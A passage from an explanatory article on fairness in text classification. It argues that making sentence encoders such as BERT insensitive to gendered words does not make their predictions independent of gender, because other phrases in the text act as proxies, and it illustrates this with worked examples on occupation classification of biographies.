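# Does making a sentence encoder insensitive to sensitive words make its predictions independent of sensitive attributes?

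## Sentence encoders, sensitive words and independent predictions

A sentence encoder is a model that turns a text into a vector of numbers, called the text's representation (or, in many papers, its "embedding"). Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, so a fairly simple classifier trained on the vectors alone can sort texts by topic, tone or the occupation of the person they describe. BERT, a language model from Google, has long been a common encoder in this research, and newer language models are also used. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) takes representations from BERT, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B without changing the models, and trains a linear classifier on them.

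Chi, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Supervised Contrastive Learning for Fair Text Classification*, write this pipeline as

X → Z → Ŷ

with X for the text, Z for the representation and Ŷ for the prediction. The encoder f gives Z = f(X), and the classifier g gives Ŷ = g(Z). Y without the hat is the true label, the answer the classifier ought to give. A is the sensitive attribute, a group characteristic such as gender or race.

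The usual illustration is a classifier that assigns occupations to biographies. For *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues collected 397,340 English biographies from a public crawl of the web, covering 28 occupations from professor (118,400 biographies) down to rapper (1,406). They removed the first sentence of each biography, which states the occupation, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. For a nurse, the remaining text might mention a degree from Lehigh University and years of experience in weight-loss surgery and patient education. Recruiters could use such a classifier to find candidates, so its errors can keep people from getting jobs. The dataset is still used for that reason, for example in *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026), which audited encoders for job recommendation on the 99,000 biographies in the dataset's test portion.

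English biographies contain many words that mark gender, such as "he", "her" and "Mrs". One family of methods takes a fixed list of these as the sensitive words and trains the encoder to be insensitive to them. *FairFil* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2021) pairs a sentence about a man who is good at basketball with the same sentence about a woman, changing only "he" and "his" to "she" and "her". It then trains a small network on top of the encoder to bring the two representations closer together. If the representation is the same with either pronoun, a classifier built on it cannot treat the two versions differently, but its predictions may still depend on gender.

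Making a sentence encoder insensitive to gendered words does not make its predictions independent of gender without further assumptions, because the rest of the text carries gender too. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) reports a result consistent with this. The study applied word-pair debiasing to a classifier, once with nineteen gendered pairs such as "man" and "woman" and once with sixteen terms for ethnic minorities. For both attributes, the difference between the groups' prediction rates changed by less than 0.05, the threshold fixed in advance, in all five training runs. A smaller effect remains possible.

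### Whose attribute

A is ambiguous because the attribute may belong to the author of the text, to the person the text describes, or to a group the text mentions. Studies of "gender bias" or "racial bias" in text use all three meanings. Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, separate the speaker's gender from that of the person spoken about, and add the gender of the person spoken to. They object to word lists partly because a list doesn't distinguish these roles.

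In *Bias in Bios*, the attribute is the gender of the person described. De-Arteaga and colleagues inferred it from the pronouns, reasoning that people usually write their own online biographies in the third person or have someone close to them do it, though the researchers could not be sure who had written any given text. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) audits German résumés that a language model generated. These résumés don't describe real people, so gender and ethnicity are those of the name assigned to each one. Chi and colleagues also use the biographies, but their second dataset consists of online comments labelled as toxic or harmless, where A records whether the comment mentions, for instance, Black people, not the commenter's own race.

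Research focuses more on the people a text describes and the groups it mentions than on whoever produced it. Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2022) explain in *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models* that this is because it is easier to tell whom a text is about. Their main exception is work on African American English, where researchers can use a dialect detector built by matching geo-located tweets with US census data on race.

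The effect of a word swap depends on what the sensitive attribute A represents. If A is whether a comment mentions Black people, the listed words nearly determine A, so swapping them changes it. If A is the author's gender, a first-person text may contain none of the listed words, in which case the swap does nothing.

### Independence and the fairness definitions

Two quantities are statistically independent when knowing one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged. In symbols, Ŷ ⟂ A means that

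P(A = a, Ŷ = ŷ) = P(A = a) × P(Ŷ = ŷ)

for every combination of values. Women make up 46.1% of the 30,000 biographies that *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) samples from *Bias in Bios*. If predictions on that sample were independent of gender, women would also make up 46.1% of the people classified as surgeons, and 46.1% of those classified as nurses.

Mutual information puts a number on the departure from independence:

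I(A; Ŷ) = Σ P(a, ŷ) log₂ [ P(a, ŷ) / (P(a) P(ŷ)) ]

The sum runs over all combinations of group and prediction, and each term compares how often a combination occurs with how often it would occur under independence. The result, measured in bits, is zero exactly when the two quantities are independent, and it reflects every form of dependence, including patterns that an ordinary correlation coefficient misses. For a long vector such as Z, it can't be calculated exactly from a sample, so Cheng and colleagues use estimated bounds instead.

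Word invariance is a different kind of property. Write s(x) for the text x with every listed word replaced by its counterpart. An encoder is word-invariant if

f(s(x)) = f(x) for every text x,

which means that the swap leaves the representation as it was. A prediction is word-invariant if g(f(s(x))) = g(f(x)), and this follows automatically when the encoder is. Neither formula contains A, or any probability. They compare two versions of one text, whereas all the definitions below compare the texts of one group of people with the texts of another. *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* (2021) sorts the field's bias metrics along this same line, into "counterfactual" metrics for variations of a sentence and "group" metrics for sets of people.

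Two of the group definitions concern the representation, and Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, set them side by side. Marginal representation independence, Z ⟂ A, requires

p(z | a) = p(z) for every group a,

so that the vectors for women's biographies, taken together, have the same distribution as the vectors for men's. Class-conditional representation independence, Z ⟂ A | Y, requires

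p(z | y, a) = p(z | y) for every group a and label y,

so that female surgeons' vectors are distributed like male surgeons', and likewise within every other occupation.

The remaining definitions concern predictions. Demographic parity is plain independence of Ŷ and A:

P(Ŷ = ŷ | A = a) = P(Ŷ = ŷ | A = b) for all groups a, b.

Demographic parity requires that every group receive each prediction at the same rate. In the test data of De-Arteaga and colleagues, women are 14.6% of the surgeons, well below their share of the data as a whole, so even a classifier that made no mistakes would violate demographic parity.

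Equalized odds asks for the same equality among people with the same true label:

P(Ŷ = ŷ | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = ŷ | Y = y, A = b).

Actual surgeons, for example, should have the same chance of being recognised as surgeons whether they are women or men. The flawless classifier meets this condition, which in information-theoretic terms is I(Ŷ; A | Y) = 0.

Calibration by group applies to classifiers that output a score R between 0 and 1 before any yes-or-no decision. It requires

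P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r.

Among women with a score of 0.7 for "surgeon", 70% are surgeons, and the same is true among men. The textbook chapter *Classification* calls these conditions independence, separation and sufficiency, though sufficiency is slightly weaker than calibration by group. Benger and Ligett's *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness* likewise pairs separation with equalized odds and sufficiency with calibration for binary classifiers.

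A classifier can be fairly insensitive to gendered words and still have a large performance gap between men and women. *Bias in Bios* tested a classifier that predicts occupation from the set of words in each biography, with no debiasing. When De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names and swapped the other gender markers, only 5.5% of its predictions changed. Yet on the original texts it recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Some of that gap may come from the pronouns, since the changed predictions could cluster in occupations like surgery.

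### How well an observer can guess the group

Dependence between prediction and attribute has a concrete meaning: someone who sees only the prediction can guess the attribute better than chance.

Suppose an occupation classifier ignores every pronoun and outputs "nurse" whenever a biography mentions patient education. Suppose also that 80% of the women's biographies and 20% of the men's mention it, and that there are as many women as men. The classifier is perfectly word-invariant. An observer who learns only whether the output was "nurse" has four possible rules: always guess "woman", always guess "man", guess "woman" on a yes and "man" on a no, or do the reverse. Either constant guess is right half the time. Guessing "woman" on a yes is right for the women who got a yes and for the men who got a no, which gives

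½ × P(yes | woman) + ½ × P(no | man) = ½ × (1 + P(yes | woman) − P(yes | man)) = (1 + gap) / 2

where gap is the difference between the two groups' rates of positive predictions. Here the gap is 0.6 and the observer is right 80% of the time. In bits, the prediction supplies about 0.28 of the one bit needed to settle the person's gender. With a gap of zero the formula gives one half, and the observer might as well toss a coin.

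Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy*, prove the same formula for groups of any size, if success is measured by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct guesses in each group. They extend the equivalence to scores, showing that a score is independent of the attribute exactly when the best possible guess from it has balanced accuracy ½. A weaker guess can miss a dependence. On census data, an existing method with a standard cut-off guessed race from a model's scores with balanced accuracy 0.50, which is chance level. Aalmoes and colleagues adjusted the cut-off for the unequal group sizes and reached 0.61. One observer's failure to guess the attribute is therefore weak evidence that the scores are independent of it, but guessing better than chance shows that they are not, sampling error aside.

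The formula also holds for more than two possible predictions if the gap is replaced by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the groups' rates over all predictions. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* reports this distance for language models prompted to pick one of the 28 occupations, without a separate encoder and classifier. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, the distance between women's and men's predicted occupations was 28.3%. Among equal numbers of women and men, an observer who saw only the predicted occupation could therefore guess the gender correctly about 64% of the time. Part of that distance reflects differences between the true occupations of the women and men in the data. This is one reason to look at equalized odds too, where the observer has to guess the gender among people with the same true occupation.

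The same reasoning applies to the representation Z. If any probe, meaning a classifier trained to predict the sensitive attribute A from Z, beats chance on fresh data, then Z and A are dependent. Parikh and colleagues say a model encodes the attribute when a probe can recover it in this way. They add that the model's classifier may not use the information a probe recovers.

### From word swap to prediction

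The inference from insensitive encoder to independent prediction has two links:

word invariance → Z ⟂ A → Ŷ ⟂ A

A parallel argument goes through Z ⟂ A | Y to equalized odds. In both arguments, the step from representation to prediction holds because the classifier's only input is Z, so it cannot reintroduce a dependence on A that Z lacks. Parikh and colleagues derive demographic parity from Z ⟂ A and equalized odds from Z ⟂ A | Y, requiring only that neither the classifier nor its decision threshold uses A.

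The weak step is the one from word invariance to an independent representation, and it is easy to miss because "independent" can describe both. Krishna, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Fairness of Text Classifiers via Prediction Sensitivity*, take a model to satisfy statistical parity (another name for demographic parity) if its output stays the same when the protected features change and all other features stay fixed. This is word invariance, with features in place of words. The "patient education" classifier meets this condition but has a gap of 0.6. A classifier can also satisfy demographic parity without word invariance. For example, a classifier could output yes for "she" biographies with an even graduation year and for "he" biographies with an odd one. If half of the women and half of the men graduated in even years, half of each group gets a yes and demographic parity holds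 exactly, although swapping the pronouns reverses every prediction. Krishna and colleagues recognize that other features can stand in for gender. They discuss words like "volleyball", and one version of their metric uses a second model, trained to predict gender, to find them.

De-Arteaga and colleagues separate the two ideas by asking what a classifier would predict from a biography if the text had used the other gender's pronouns, and what it would predict if the person had been of the other gender. Swapping words answers the first question, but answering the second would also require changing everything else that goes with gender.

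They also write down what would have to be true for the listed words to be the whole story. Let X̃ be the biography with first names and gendered pronouns and titles deleted. The condition is

P(X̃ = x̃ | A = a, Y = y) = P(X̃ = x̃ | A = b, Y = y),

that is, women and men in the same occupation have biographies that differ in nothing but the deleted words. Cheng and colleagues build a similar premise into FairFil when they assume that the bias in a sentence's representation comes only from its sensitive words. A word-invariant encoder can still draw on everything in the text except which version of the listed words it contains, so if the condition fails, the representation may differ between groups after all. In *Bias in Bios* it does fail: from the stripped biographies, in a sample with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation, a gender classifier was right up to 68.2% of the time.

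## How encoders are made insensitive to sensitive words

Researchers make a model insensitive to a list of words by changing the text, changing the classifier's training, or editing the representation. Even if training met its objective exactly, most of these methods would achieve word invariance at best. The exception is a penalty in FairFil that would also make the representation independent of gender, but only for certain sentences and only if the penalty reached a value that training is unlikely to reach.

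### Replacing, swapping and pairing words

*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) compares three methods on a classifier that predicts whether an online comment is toxic. The sensitive attribute is the group a comment mentions. The uncorrected classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance.

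The simplest method, which Garg and colleagues call blindness, replaces every listed identity term with the same placeholder before the text reaches the model. Two comments that differ only in a listed term become the same string, so word invariance holds exactly, whatever the model does afterwards. Both example sentences now scored 0.61. To measure sensitivity more broadly, Garg and colleagues took short non-toxic comments from another forum and averaged the change in predicted toxicity when one identity term replaced another. This gap was 0.140 for the uncorrected model and zero under blindness. For terms that were not on the list, blindness made almost no difference (0.090 against 0.091). Blindness also can't match "Christians go to church" with "Jews go to temple", where two words have to change together, and the model can still discriminate using other words associated with the group.

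Counterfactual augmentation leaves the terms in place and adds swapped copies of the training texts, each with the label of the original. Suppose every text x has one counterpart s(x) and the training data contain both. Each label then occurs as often with x as with s(x), so

P(Y = y | x) = P(Y = y | s(x))

in the augmented data, and a classifier that reproduced these probabilities exactly would be word-invariant. Real classifiers only approximate them. In the toxicity experiment augmentation lowered the gap from 0.140 to 0.127, and on non-toxic sentences built from simple templates the gap rose from 0.180 to 0.226.

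Augmentation also depends on good word swaps. In *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification*, Lohia (2022) points out that changing one word at a time can produce implausible sentences, such as one that places a statue of Vishnu in a church. Lohia's method changes listed words individually and in combination, so that "She is going to church" also yields "He is going to temple", and uses a grammar checker and language models to filter out implausible results. This handles more of the listed words correctly, but the method leaves phrases like "patient education" unchanged because they have no counterpart.

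Counterfactual logit pairing puts the comparison into the training loss. A logit is the raw score that a classifier converts into a probability. Writing ℓ(x) for the logit of text x, J for the ordinary classification loss and x′ for a randomly chosen swapped version of x, Garg and colleagues minimise

Σ J(x, y) + λ Σ E |ℓ(x) − ℓ(x′)|

where E averages over the possible swaps and λ sets the weight of the pairing term. If that term reached zero, every training text would get the same prediction as all its swapped versions. With λ = 5 the gap fell to 0.002, and to 0.076 for terms outside the list. Training achieved this largely by moving the identity terms' own vectors together. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.87, against 0.25 in the uncorrected model. The result is close to blindness, although nobody removed the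 words.

Logit pairing constrains only the final score. Two different representations can produce the same logit, so the guarantee applies only to the trained classifier, not to other classifiers later built on the same encoder.

Treating swapped texts equally can also be undesirable. "That's so gay" is more plausibly an insult than "That's so straight", and a model that must score them alike will get one of them wrong. Garg and colleagues tried to avoid this by pairing only non-toxic comments, but the gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029 because the vectors for identity terms had moved closer together for all texts. The methods had mixed effects on error rates across groups, which a later section discusses.

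### Certified substitution training

Augmentation and logit pairing use only some of the possible swaps and provide no guarantee about the rest. When many words in a text can be replaced, there are too many combinations to check. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) allowed each word in a film review to be replaced with any of a few near-synonyms, which gave the median review 10³¹ versions. They therefore computed a bound that covers every version at once.

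The technique, interval bound propagation, starts from the vectors of all the words allowed at a given position and finds the smallest box that contains them, meaning the lowest and highest value on each coordinate. It then works through the network layer by layer, calculating the lowest and highest value each unit could take for any input in the boxes. At the end it has an upper bound u(x) on the loss for the worst version of x. Training minimises

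Σ [(1 − κ) × loss(x) + κ × u(x)]

where κ, between 0 and 1, grows as training proceeds. If the bounds show that even the worst version gets the correct label, the text has a certificate: no combination of allowed swaps changes the prediction. On film reviews with adversarially chosen substitutions, models trained in this way were right 75% of the time, against 8% for ordinary training and 35% for augmentation. A text without a certificate may still be safe, since the bounds are looser than they need to be. They loosen further with every layer, and *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) found them unusable for BERT.

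Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, get round this by treating the model as a black box. They replace each word at random with one from a set of neighbouring words, run the classifier on many such variants, and output the most frequent prediction. The neighbour sets of two interchangeable words overlap, so the vote shares for two versions of a text can differ only by a limited amount q:

q = 1 − (product of the overlaps at the positions that may change)

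where an overlap of 1 means identical neighbour sets. If the winning label leads the runner-up by more than 2q, no allowed swap can alter the outcome. Should "he" and "she" have identical neighbour sets, and no other words be interchangeable, q is zero and the vote is the same for both pronouns. Smoothing then amounts to a randomised form of blindness.

In practice the vote shares are estimated from a sample, so the certificate holds at a chosen level of confidence. Ye and colleagues certified correct predictions for 87.35% of film reviews with BERT. Larger neighbour sets make q smaller but distort the text more. In a network smaller than BERT, ordinary accuracy fell from 88.5% with 20 neighbours per word to 67.5% with 1,000.

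Both techniques were built for synonyms. Pruksachatkun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) applied them to toxicity and occupation classifiers in *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?*. They noticed that the standard substitution sets don't include replacing "girl" with "boy", so in some runs they added gender pairs such as "he" and "she". *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) trains the word vectors themselves so that gender-related words lie in one region of the vector space, which makes substitutions among them easier to verify.

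Such a certificate is the strongest evidence of word invariance available for a given text. But it covers only swaps within the substitution sets, so it would not rule out a gap like the one in the "patient education" classifier.

### Subtracting a gender direction

Sent-Debias leaves the text and the encoder as they are and edits the representation. Liang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, considered it too expensive to retrain a large encoder whenever someone discovers a new bias. They look instead for a direction in the vector space that stands for gender, in four steps:

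1. List word pairs such as "man" and "woman" or "he" and "she".
2. Find natural sentences that contain one of these words, and write the counterpart of each sentence.
3. Encode both versions and apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Keep the first k directions, v₁ to vₖ.
4. Subtract from any new representation h its components along those directions:

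ĥ = h − Σ ⟨h, vⱼ⟩ vⱼ

Here ⟨h, vⱼ⟩ is the length of h's shadow on the direction vⱼ.

The third step should centre each pair of vectors on its midpoint, which leaves only the differences within pairs that the method needs. As written, the paper's formula instead subtracts the mean of all sentences of the same gender. This would remove the average difference between the genders before the analysis, so the formula may contain a notation error.

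Step 4 guarantees that ĥ has no component along the chosen directions, which is weaker than word invariance. The two versions of a sentence x get the same representation only if the difference f(x) − f(s(x)) lies entirely within those directions, and word invariance requires this for every x. *FairLangProc* (2025), a Python package that implements the method, notes that users generally keep only one direction. Swapping "he" for "she" would then have to move the representation along the same line in a sentence about surgery as in one about basketball. Cheng and colleagues object that this is a strong linearity assumption. The subtraction affects proxies only to the extent that the encoder places them along the gender direction.

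Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that a method should ideally leave a sentence like "she gave birth to me" unchanged. They applied the subtraction to every sentence because they couldn't reliably separate gendered sentences from neutral ones. Another limit is that they had to re-estimate the directions each time they fine-tuned BERT, that is, trained it further on a particular task.

### FairFil and its contrastive term

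FairFil replaces the subtraction with a learned transformation. A one-layer network, the filter, turns the vector from a fixed BERT into a new vector for a classifier to use. Cheng and colleagues trained the filter on 183,060 sentences from the corpora that Liang and colleagues had used, which include Wikipedia articles, film reviews, Reddit posts and television dialogue. They also used the same list of gendered words. The filter gives the vector d for a sentence x and d′ for its swapped version x′.

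Training uses no data on anyone's actual gender. All its information about gender comes from the word list, so the method needs the assumption, mentioned earlier, that bias in a sentence's representation comes only from its sensitive words. Cheng and colleagues call this assumption reasonable but do not test it.

The filter learns by minimising

L = −I_NCE + β × I_CLUB

where β is the weight of a debiasing penalty. The first term, InfoNCE, is an estimate of the mutual information between d and d′. For a batch of N sentences,

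I_NCE = (1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(score(dᵢ, d′ᵢ)) / ( (1/N) Σⱼ exp(score(dᵢ, d′ⱼ)) ) ]

Given dᵢ, a score function must pick out the swapped version of the same sentence from the swapped versions of all the sentences in the batch. If the correct version scores far higher than the others, the fraction approaches N and the term approaches its maximum of log N. FairFil uses batches of 128, so the maximum is about 4.85 with natural logarithms, or 7 bits.

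The formula does not require d and d′ to be equal, because the score function is itself a small network trained together with the filter. For example, a filter could output +1 in its first coordinate for "he" and −1 for "she", and keep the rest of the sentence's content in the other coordinates. A score function that ignores the first coordinate would match the pairs just as well as if the filter had deleted it. The contrastive term would be at its best value, but a classifier could still read the pronoun from the representation. A fixed score function such as cosine similarity would at least give identical vectors the highest possible score.

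Mutual information itself has the same weakness. In *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) stress that mutual information does not change when an invertible function transforms either variable. Processing the two variables separately can never increase it either. A filter that left BERT's vectors unchanged would therefore already achieve the highest possible mutual information between d and d′, while keeping all the original bias.

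The representations an encoder learns depend on more than the mutual information it is trained to maximise. Tschannen and colleagues trained encoders that were invertible by construction on the two halves of handwritten digits, so the true mutual information could not change. The estimate still rose during training, and the representations became more useful for recognising digits. They attribute such effects to the design of the networks and the estimator. FairFil's contrastive term may well push d and d′ together in practice, but whether it does needs to be measured in each case.

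For proxies, the term works in the wrong direction, because it favors keeping them in d. If a biography mentions patient education, so does its swapped version, and the mention helps to distinguish the true partner from the other 127 candidates. Removing it from d can make the matching harder but never easier. The same is true of "volleyball" and anything else the swap doesn't change.

Even under ideal conditions, contrastive training on FairFil's sentence pairs would preserve proxies for gender. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, divide the factors behind an observation into content, which stays the same between two versions of it, and style, which may change. They prove that under certain conditions, training on such pairs recovers exactly the content, up to an invertible transformation.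 *Self-Supervised Disentanglement by Leveraging Structure in Data Augmentations* (2023) restates the result for contrastive learning in general. If those conditions held for FairFil's pairs, the representation would discard the listed words as style and preserve everything else in the sentence as content, including every proxy for gender.

### FairFil's penalty on the sensitive word

The penalty aims at more. It takes a listed word from the sentence, represents it by its BERT word vector w, and tries to minimise the mutual information between w and the filtered representation d. For minimising, a lower bound on mutual information is of little use, because, as *FairEnc* (2026) explains for a medical image-and-text model, the bound can collapse while the true dependence stays where it was. Cheng and colleagues therefore use an upper bound from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers,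 Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*. In FairFil it takes the form

I_CLUB = (1/N) Σᵢ [ log q(wᵢ | dᵢ) − (1/N) Σⱼ log q(wⱼ | dᵢ) ]

where q is another small network, trained to predict the sensitive word's vector from d. The first part measures how well q predicts the word that was really in the sentence, and the second how well the same prediction fits words from the batch at large. The difference is large when d gives the word away.

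Suppose the true mutual information I(d; w) reached exactly zero, and suppose the word fixes the attribute, as when "she" always refers to the woman a biography is about. The attribute A is then a function of w, and a function of w cannot have more to do with d than w itself does:

I(d; A) ≤ I(d; w) = 0

If the penalty were zero, the representation would be independent of gender, and any classifier that used only d would satisfy demographic parity. This would hold for sentences that contain listed words and are distributed like the training data, even if the assumption about the source of bias were false. In the "patient education" example, a representation that shows whether the phrase occurs carries information about the pronoun, so its penalty could not be zero. The penalty and the contrastive term therefore conflict for this proxy.

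That conflict exists only because the algorithm computes the penalty on the original sentences. If it used both versions of each sentence equally often, every context would occur with "he" exactly as often as with "she", so context and pronoun would be independent in the training data. The filter could then keep every proxy without increasing the penalty.

In practice, the penalty doesn't guarantee independence, partly because FairFil minimises an estimate of the mutual information. If q is the exact conditional distribution of w given d, the CLUB formula is an upper bound on the mutual information and equals it only when w and d are independent. With a learned q, the formula is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge in the CLUB paper. They prove that it still works if q is accurate enough, but a poor q can hide any amount of dependence. If q does not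 depend on d, both parts of the formula become the average of log q(w) over the batch, and the penalty is zero whatever d contains. FairFil's q is a Gaussian whose mean and variance come from two-layer networks, and it has to stay accurate as the filter changes during training. Song and Ermon (2019) had already found, in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, that the neural estimators of the time failed basic consistency checks, such as the rule that processing a variable cannot add information. Because the filter is trained to minimise a weighted sum, the penalty may also stay above zero if that improves matching.

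Independence in the training sentences may not carry over to other texts. If mentions of surgery occur equally often with "he" and "she" in film reviews and Reddit posts, the filter could keep that information without being penalized in training. The information would still help distinguish women from men in a set of professional biographies where male surgeons outnumber female ones. FairFil's own tests add another mismatch, because Cheng and colleagues freeze the trained filter and then fine-tune BERT underneath it, so the filter receives a kind of vector it was not trained on.

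Finally, many sentences, including many in first-person texts, contain no listed word, so there is no w for the penalty to use. In others, the listed word refers to somebody else, as "her" does in a man's biography that thanks his wife. Independence from that word would not be independence from the gender of the person described.

### The association test

To measure bias, both Sent-Debias and FairFil rely on the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which May, Wang and colleagues (2019) introduced in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*. It adapts a test for word vectors that in turn imitates a psychological test of people's implicit associations. The researcher puts single words into bland templates such as "This is ___" and encodes the results. One of the tests asks whether male names are closer to career words, and female names to family words, than the other way round.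 For each name sentence n, the association is

a(n) = average cosine similarity of n to the career sentences − average cosine similarity of n to the family sentences

and the effect size is

[ average a(n) for male names − average a(n) for female names ] / standard deviation of a(n) over all names

An effect size of zero means that, on average, the encoder associates the two sets of names with career and family to the same degree. A permutation test reshuffles the names between the two sets many times to check whether a difference could be due to chance.

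May and colleagues warn that the test can reveal bias but cannot show that there is none. Its results were also inconsistent. For BERT, the link between gender and maths versus art was highly significant (p = 0.00001), but the closely related link between gender and science versus art was not significant (p = 0.14). The researchers suspect that cosine similarity may be a poor measure for such encoders, and recommend that future work consider measuring bias in applications instead.

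Cheng and colleagues averaged the absolute effect sizes of six gender tests. Lower values mean weaker measured associations:

| Encoder | Unmodified | Sent-Debias | FairFil without penalty | FairFil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT as released | 0.354 | 0.256 | 0.179 | 0.150 |
| BERT fine-tuned on film-review sentiment | 0.291 | 0.212 | 0.191 | 0.182 |
| BERT fine-tuned on grammatical acceptability | 0.181 | 0.217 | 0.141 | 0.120 |
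| BERT fine-tuned on matching questions to answers | 0.365 | 0.321 | 0.266 | 0.222 |

On BERT as released, FairFil more than halves the average, and most of the reduction comes from the contrastive term. But some associations increase: in BERT fine-tuned on film reviews, the association between gendered terms and career or family was 0.010 without FairFil and 0.377 with it. Cheng and colleagues give no significance levels for these figures. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) judged the SEAT results for Sent-Debias not statistically significant, and therefore not proof that the method had reduced bias.

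None of this directly addresses proxies. The test sentences put a name or a single word in a neutral frame, so they never include a phrase like "patient education". An encoder could therefore score zero on them even if its representations of real biographies differed sharply between women and men.

The remaining experiments measured how much useful information the filter preserves. Accuracy fell from 92.7% to 91.6% on film-review sentiment, from 57.6% to 56.5% on grammatical acceptability, and from 91.3% to 90.8% on questions and answers. It fell more with Sent-Debias on all three tasks. Cheng and colleagues did not test whether any classifier's predictions depended on gender.

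## How the attribute survives in the rest of the text

The "patient education" classifier does not use any pronouns, but it makes positive predictions at different rates for women and men. Adding true labels to the example also shows what happens to equalized odds and calibration.

### A pronoun and a proxy

Take 1,000 biographies of women (A = 1) and 1,000 of men (A = 0). Each contains a pronoun, S, that reveals the person's gender. Let W = 1 if the biography mentions patient education and W = 0 if it doesn't. As before, 80% of the women's biographies mention it, and 20% of the men's. Let Y = 1 for nurses, and suppose that 70% of the people with W = 1 are nurses but only 30% of those with W = 0, regardless of gender. That gives these numbers of people:

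| | W = 1, nurse | W = 1, not a nurse | W = 0, nurse | W = 0, not a nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 560 | 240 | 60 | 140 |
| Men | 140 | 60 | 240 | 560 |

The encoder outputs W and nothing else, so it is exactly word-invariant.

The 0.28 bits of information about gender mentioned earlier follow from these numbers. Of the 1,000 biographies with W = 1, 800 describe women, and of the 1,000 with W = 0, 800 describe men. Without W, the uncertainty about a person's gender is one bit. With W, whichever value it takes, the uncertainty is

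−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.722 bits

so that

I(A; W) = 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits.

If the classifier predicts "nurse" whenever W = 1, so that Ŷ = W, it produces these rates:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Positive predictions, as a share of everyone | 800 / 1,000 = 0.8 | 200 / 1,000 = 0.2 |
| True positive rate (nurses predicted to be nurses) | 560 / 620 = 0.903 | 140 / 380 = 0.368 |
| False positive rate (others predicted to be nurses) | 240 / 380 = 0.632 | 60 / 620 = 0.097 |

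The results in the first row violate demographic parity, and those in the other two violate equalized odds. The classifier correctly identifies nine in ten female nurses but fewer than four in ten male nurses.

The classifier is still calibrated by group if it outputs a score of 0.7 when W = 1 and 0.3 when W = 0. Among people with the higher score, 560 of 800 women and 140 of 200 men are nurses, which is 70% in both groups. Among people with the lower score, 60 of 200 women and 240 of 800 men are nurses, which is 30% in both. A company that tested this classifier only with pronoun swaps and a calibration check would find nothing wrong.

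Bad training is not to blame for the gap. The classifier is right about 1,400 of the 2,000 people, and no classifier could do better with both W and the pronoun, because the pronoun says nothing more about a person's occupation once W is known. Nor can a different classifier on the same encoder remove the gap while still using the text. Let g(1) and g(0) be the probabilities of predicting "nurse" with and without the mention. The difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions is

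[0.8 g(1) + 0.2 g(0)] − [0.2 g(1) + 0.8 g(0)] = 0.6 × [g(1) − g(0)]

which is zero only if g(1) = g(0), when the prediction ignores the biography altogether. The gaps in true and false positive rates are both 0.535 × [g(1) − g(0)], so equalized odds has the same price. If a person's gender affects whether the biography mentions patient education, the classifier also violates counterfactual invariance, which word swaps do not test.

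A text usually contains many proxies, most of them weaker than this one. Suppose a phrase occurs in 60% of women's biographies and 40% of men's. An observer who guesses gender from that phrase is right 60% of the time. With nine such phrases that occur independently within each gender, guessing by majority is right 73% of the time, and with 25 phrases, 85%. Real phrases overlap in what they reveal, so accuracy rises more slowly, but a text can reveal the attribute even if no single word does.

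### Equal rates although every swap matters

The earlier classifier with even and odd graduation years satisfied demographic parity although every pronoun swap reversed its prediction. In general form, B is the result of a fair coin toss that the text records, independent of everything else about the person, and the classifier reads A from the pronoun and outputs

Ŷ = A xor B

which is 1 when A and B differ and 0 when they are equal. Then

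P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = P(B = 0) = ½
P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(B = 1) = ½

and demographic parity holds exactly.

The same holds for representations. An encoder that outputs A xor B satisfies Z ⟂ A, even though f(s(x)) differs from f(x) for every text. It also satisfies Z ⟂ A | Y, because the coin is unrelated to occupation.

Such a classifier is useless, and its parity holds only if the coin is fair. If the coin lands on 1 with probability 0.55, the rates become 0.45 and 0.55, a gap of ten points. It is easier to imagine a less extreme classifier that treats "she" as evidence for a positive prediction in some biographies and against it in others, so that the two effects roughly cancel in the totals. Swapping pronouns would reveal this dependence, though comparing group rates would not.

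### Identity terms in separate contexts

Garg and colleagues argue this in both directions for comments that mention a group. They consider two identity terms that never occur in the same contexts, for example if "Muslim" appeared only in comments about food and "Christian" only in comments about music.

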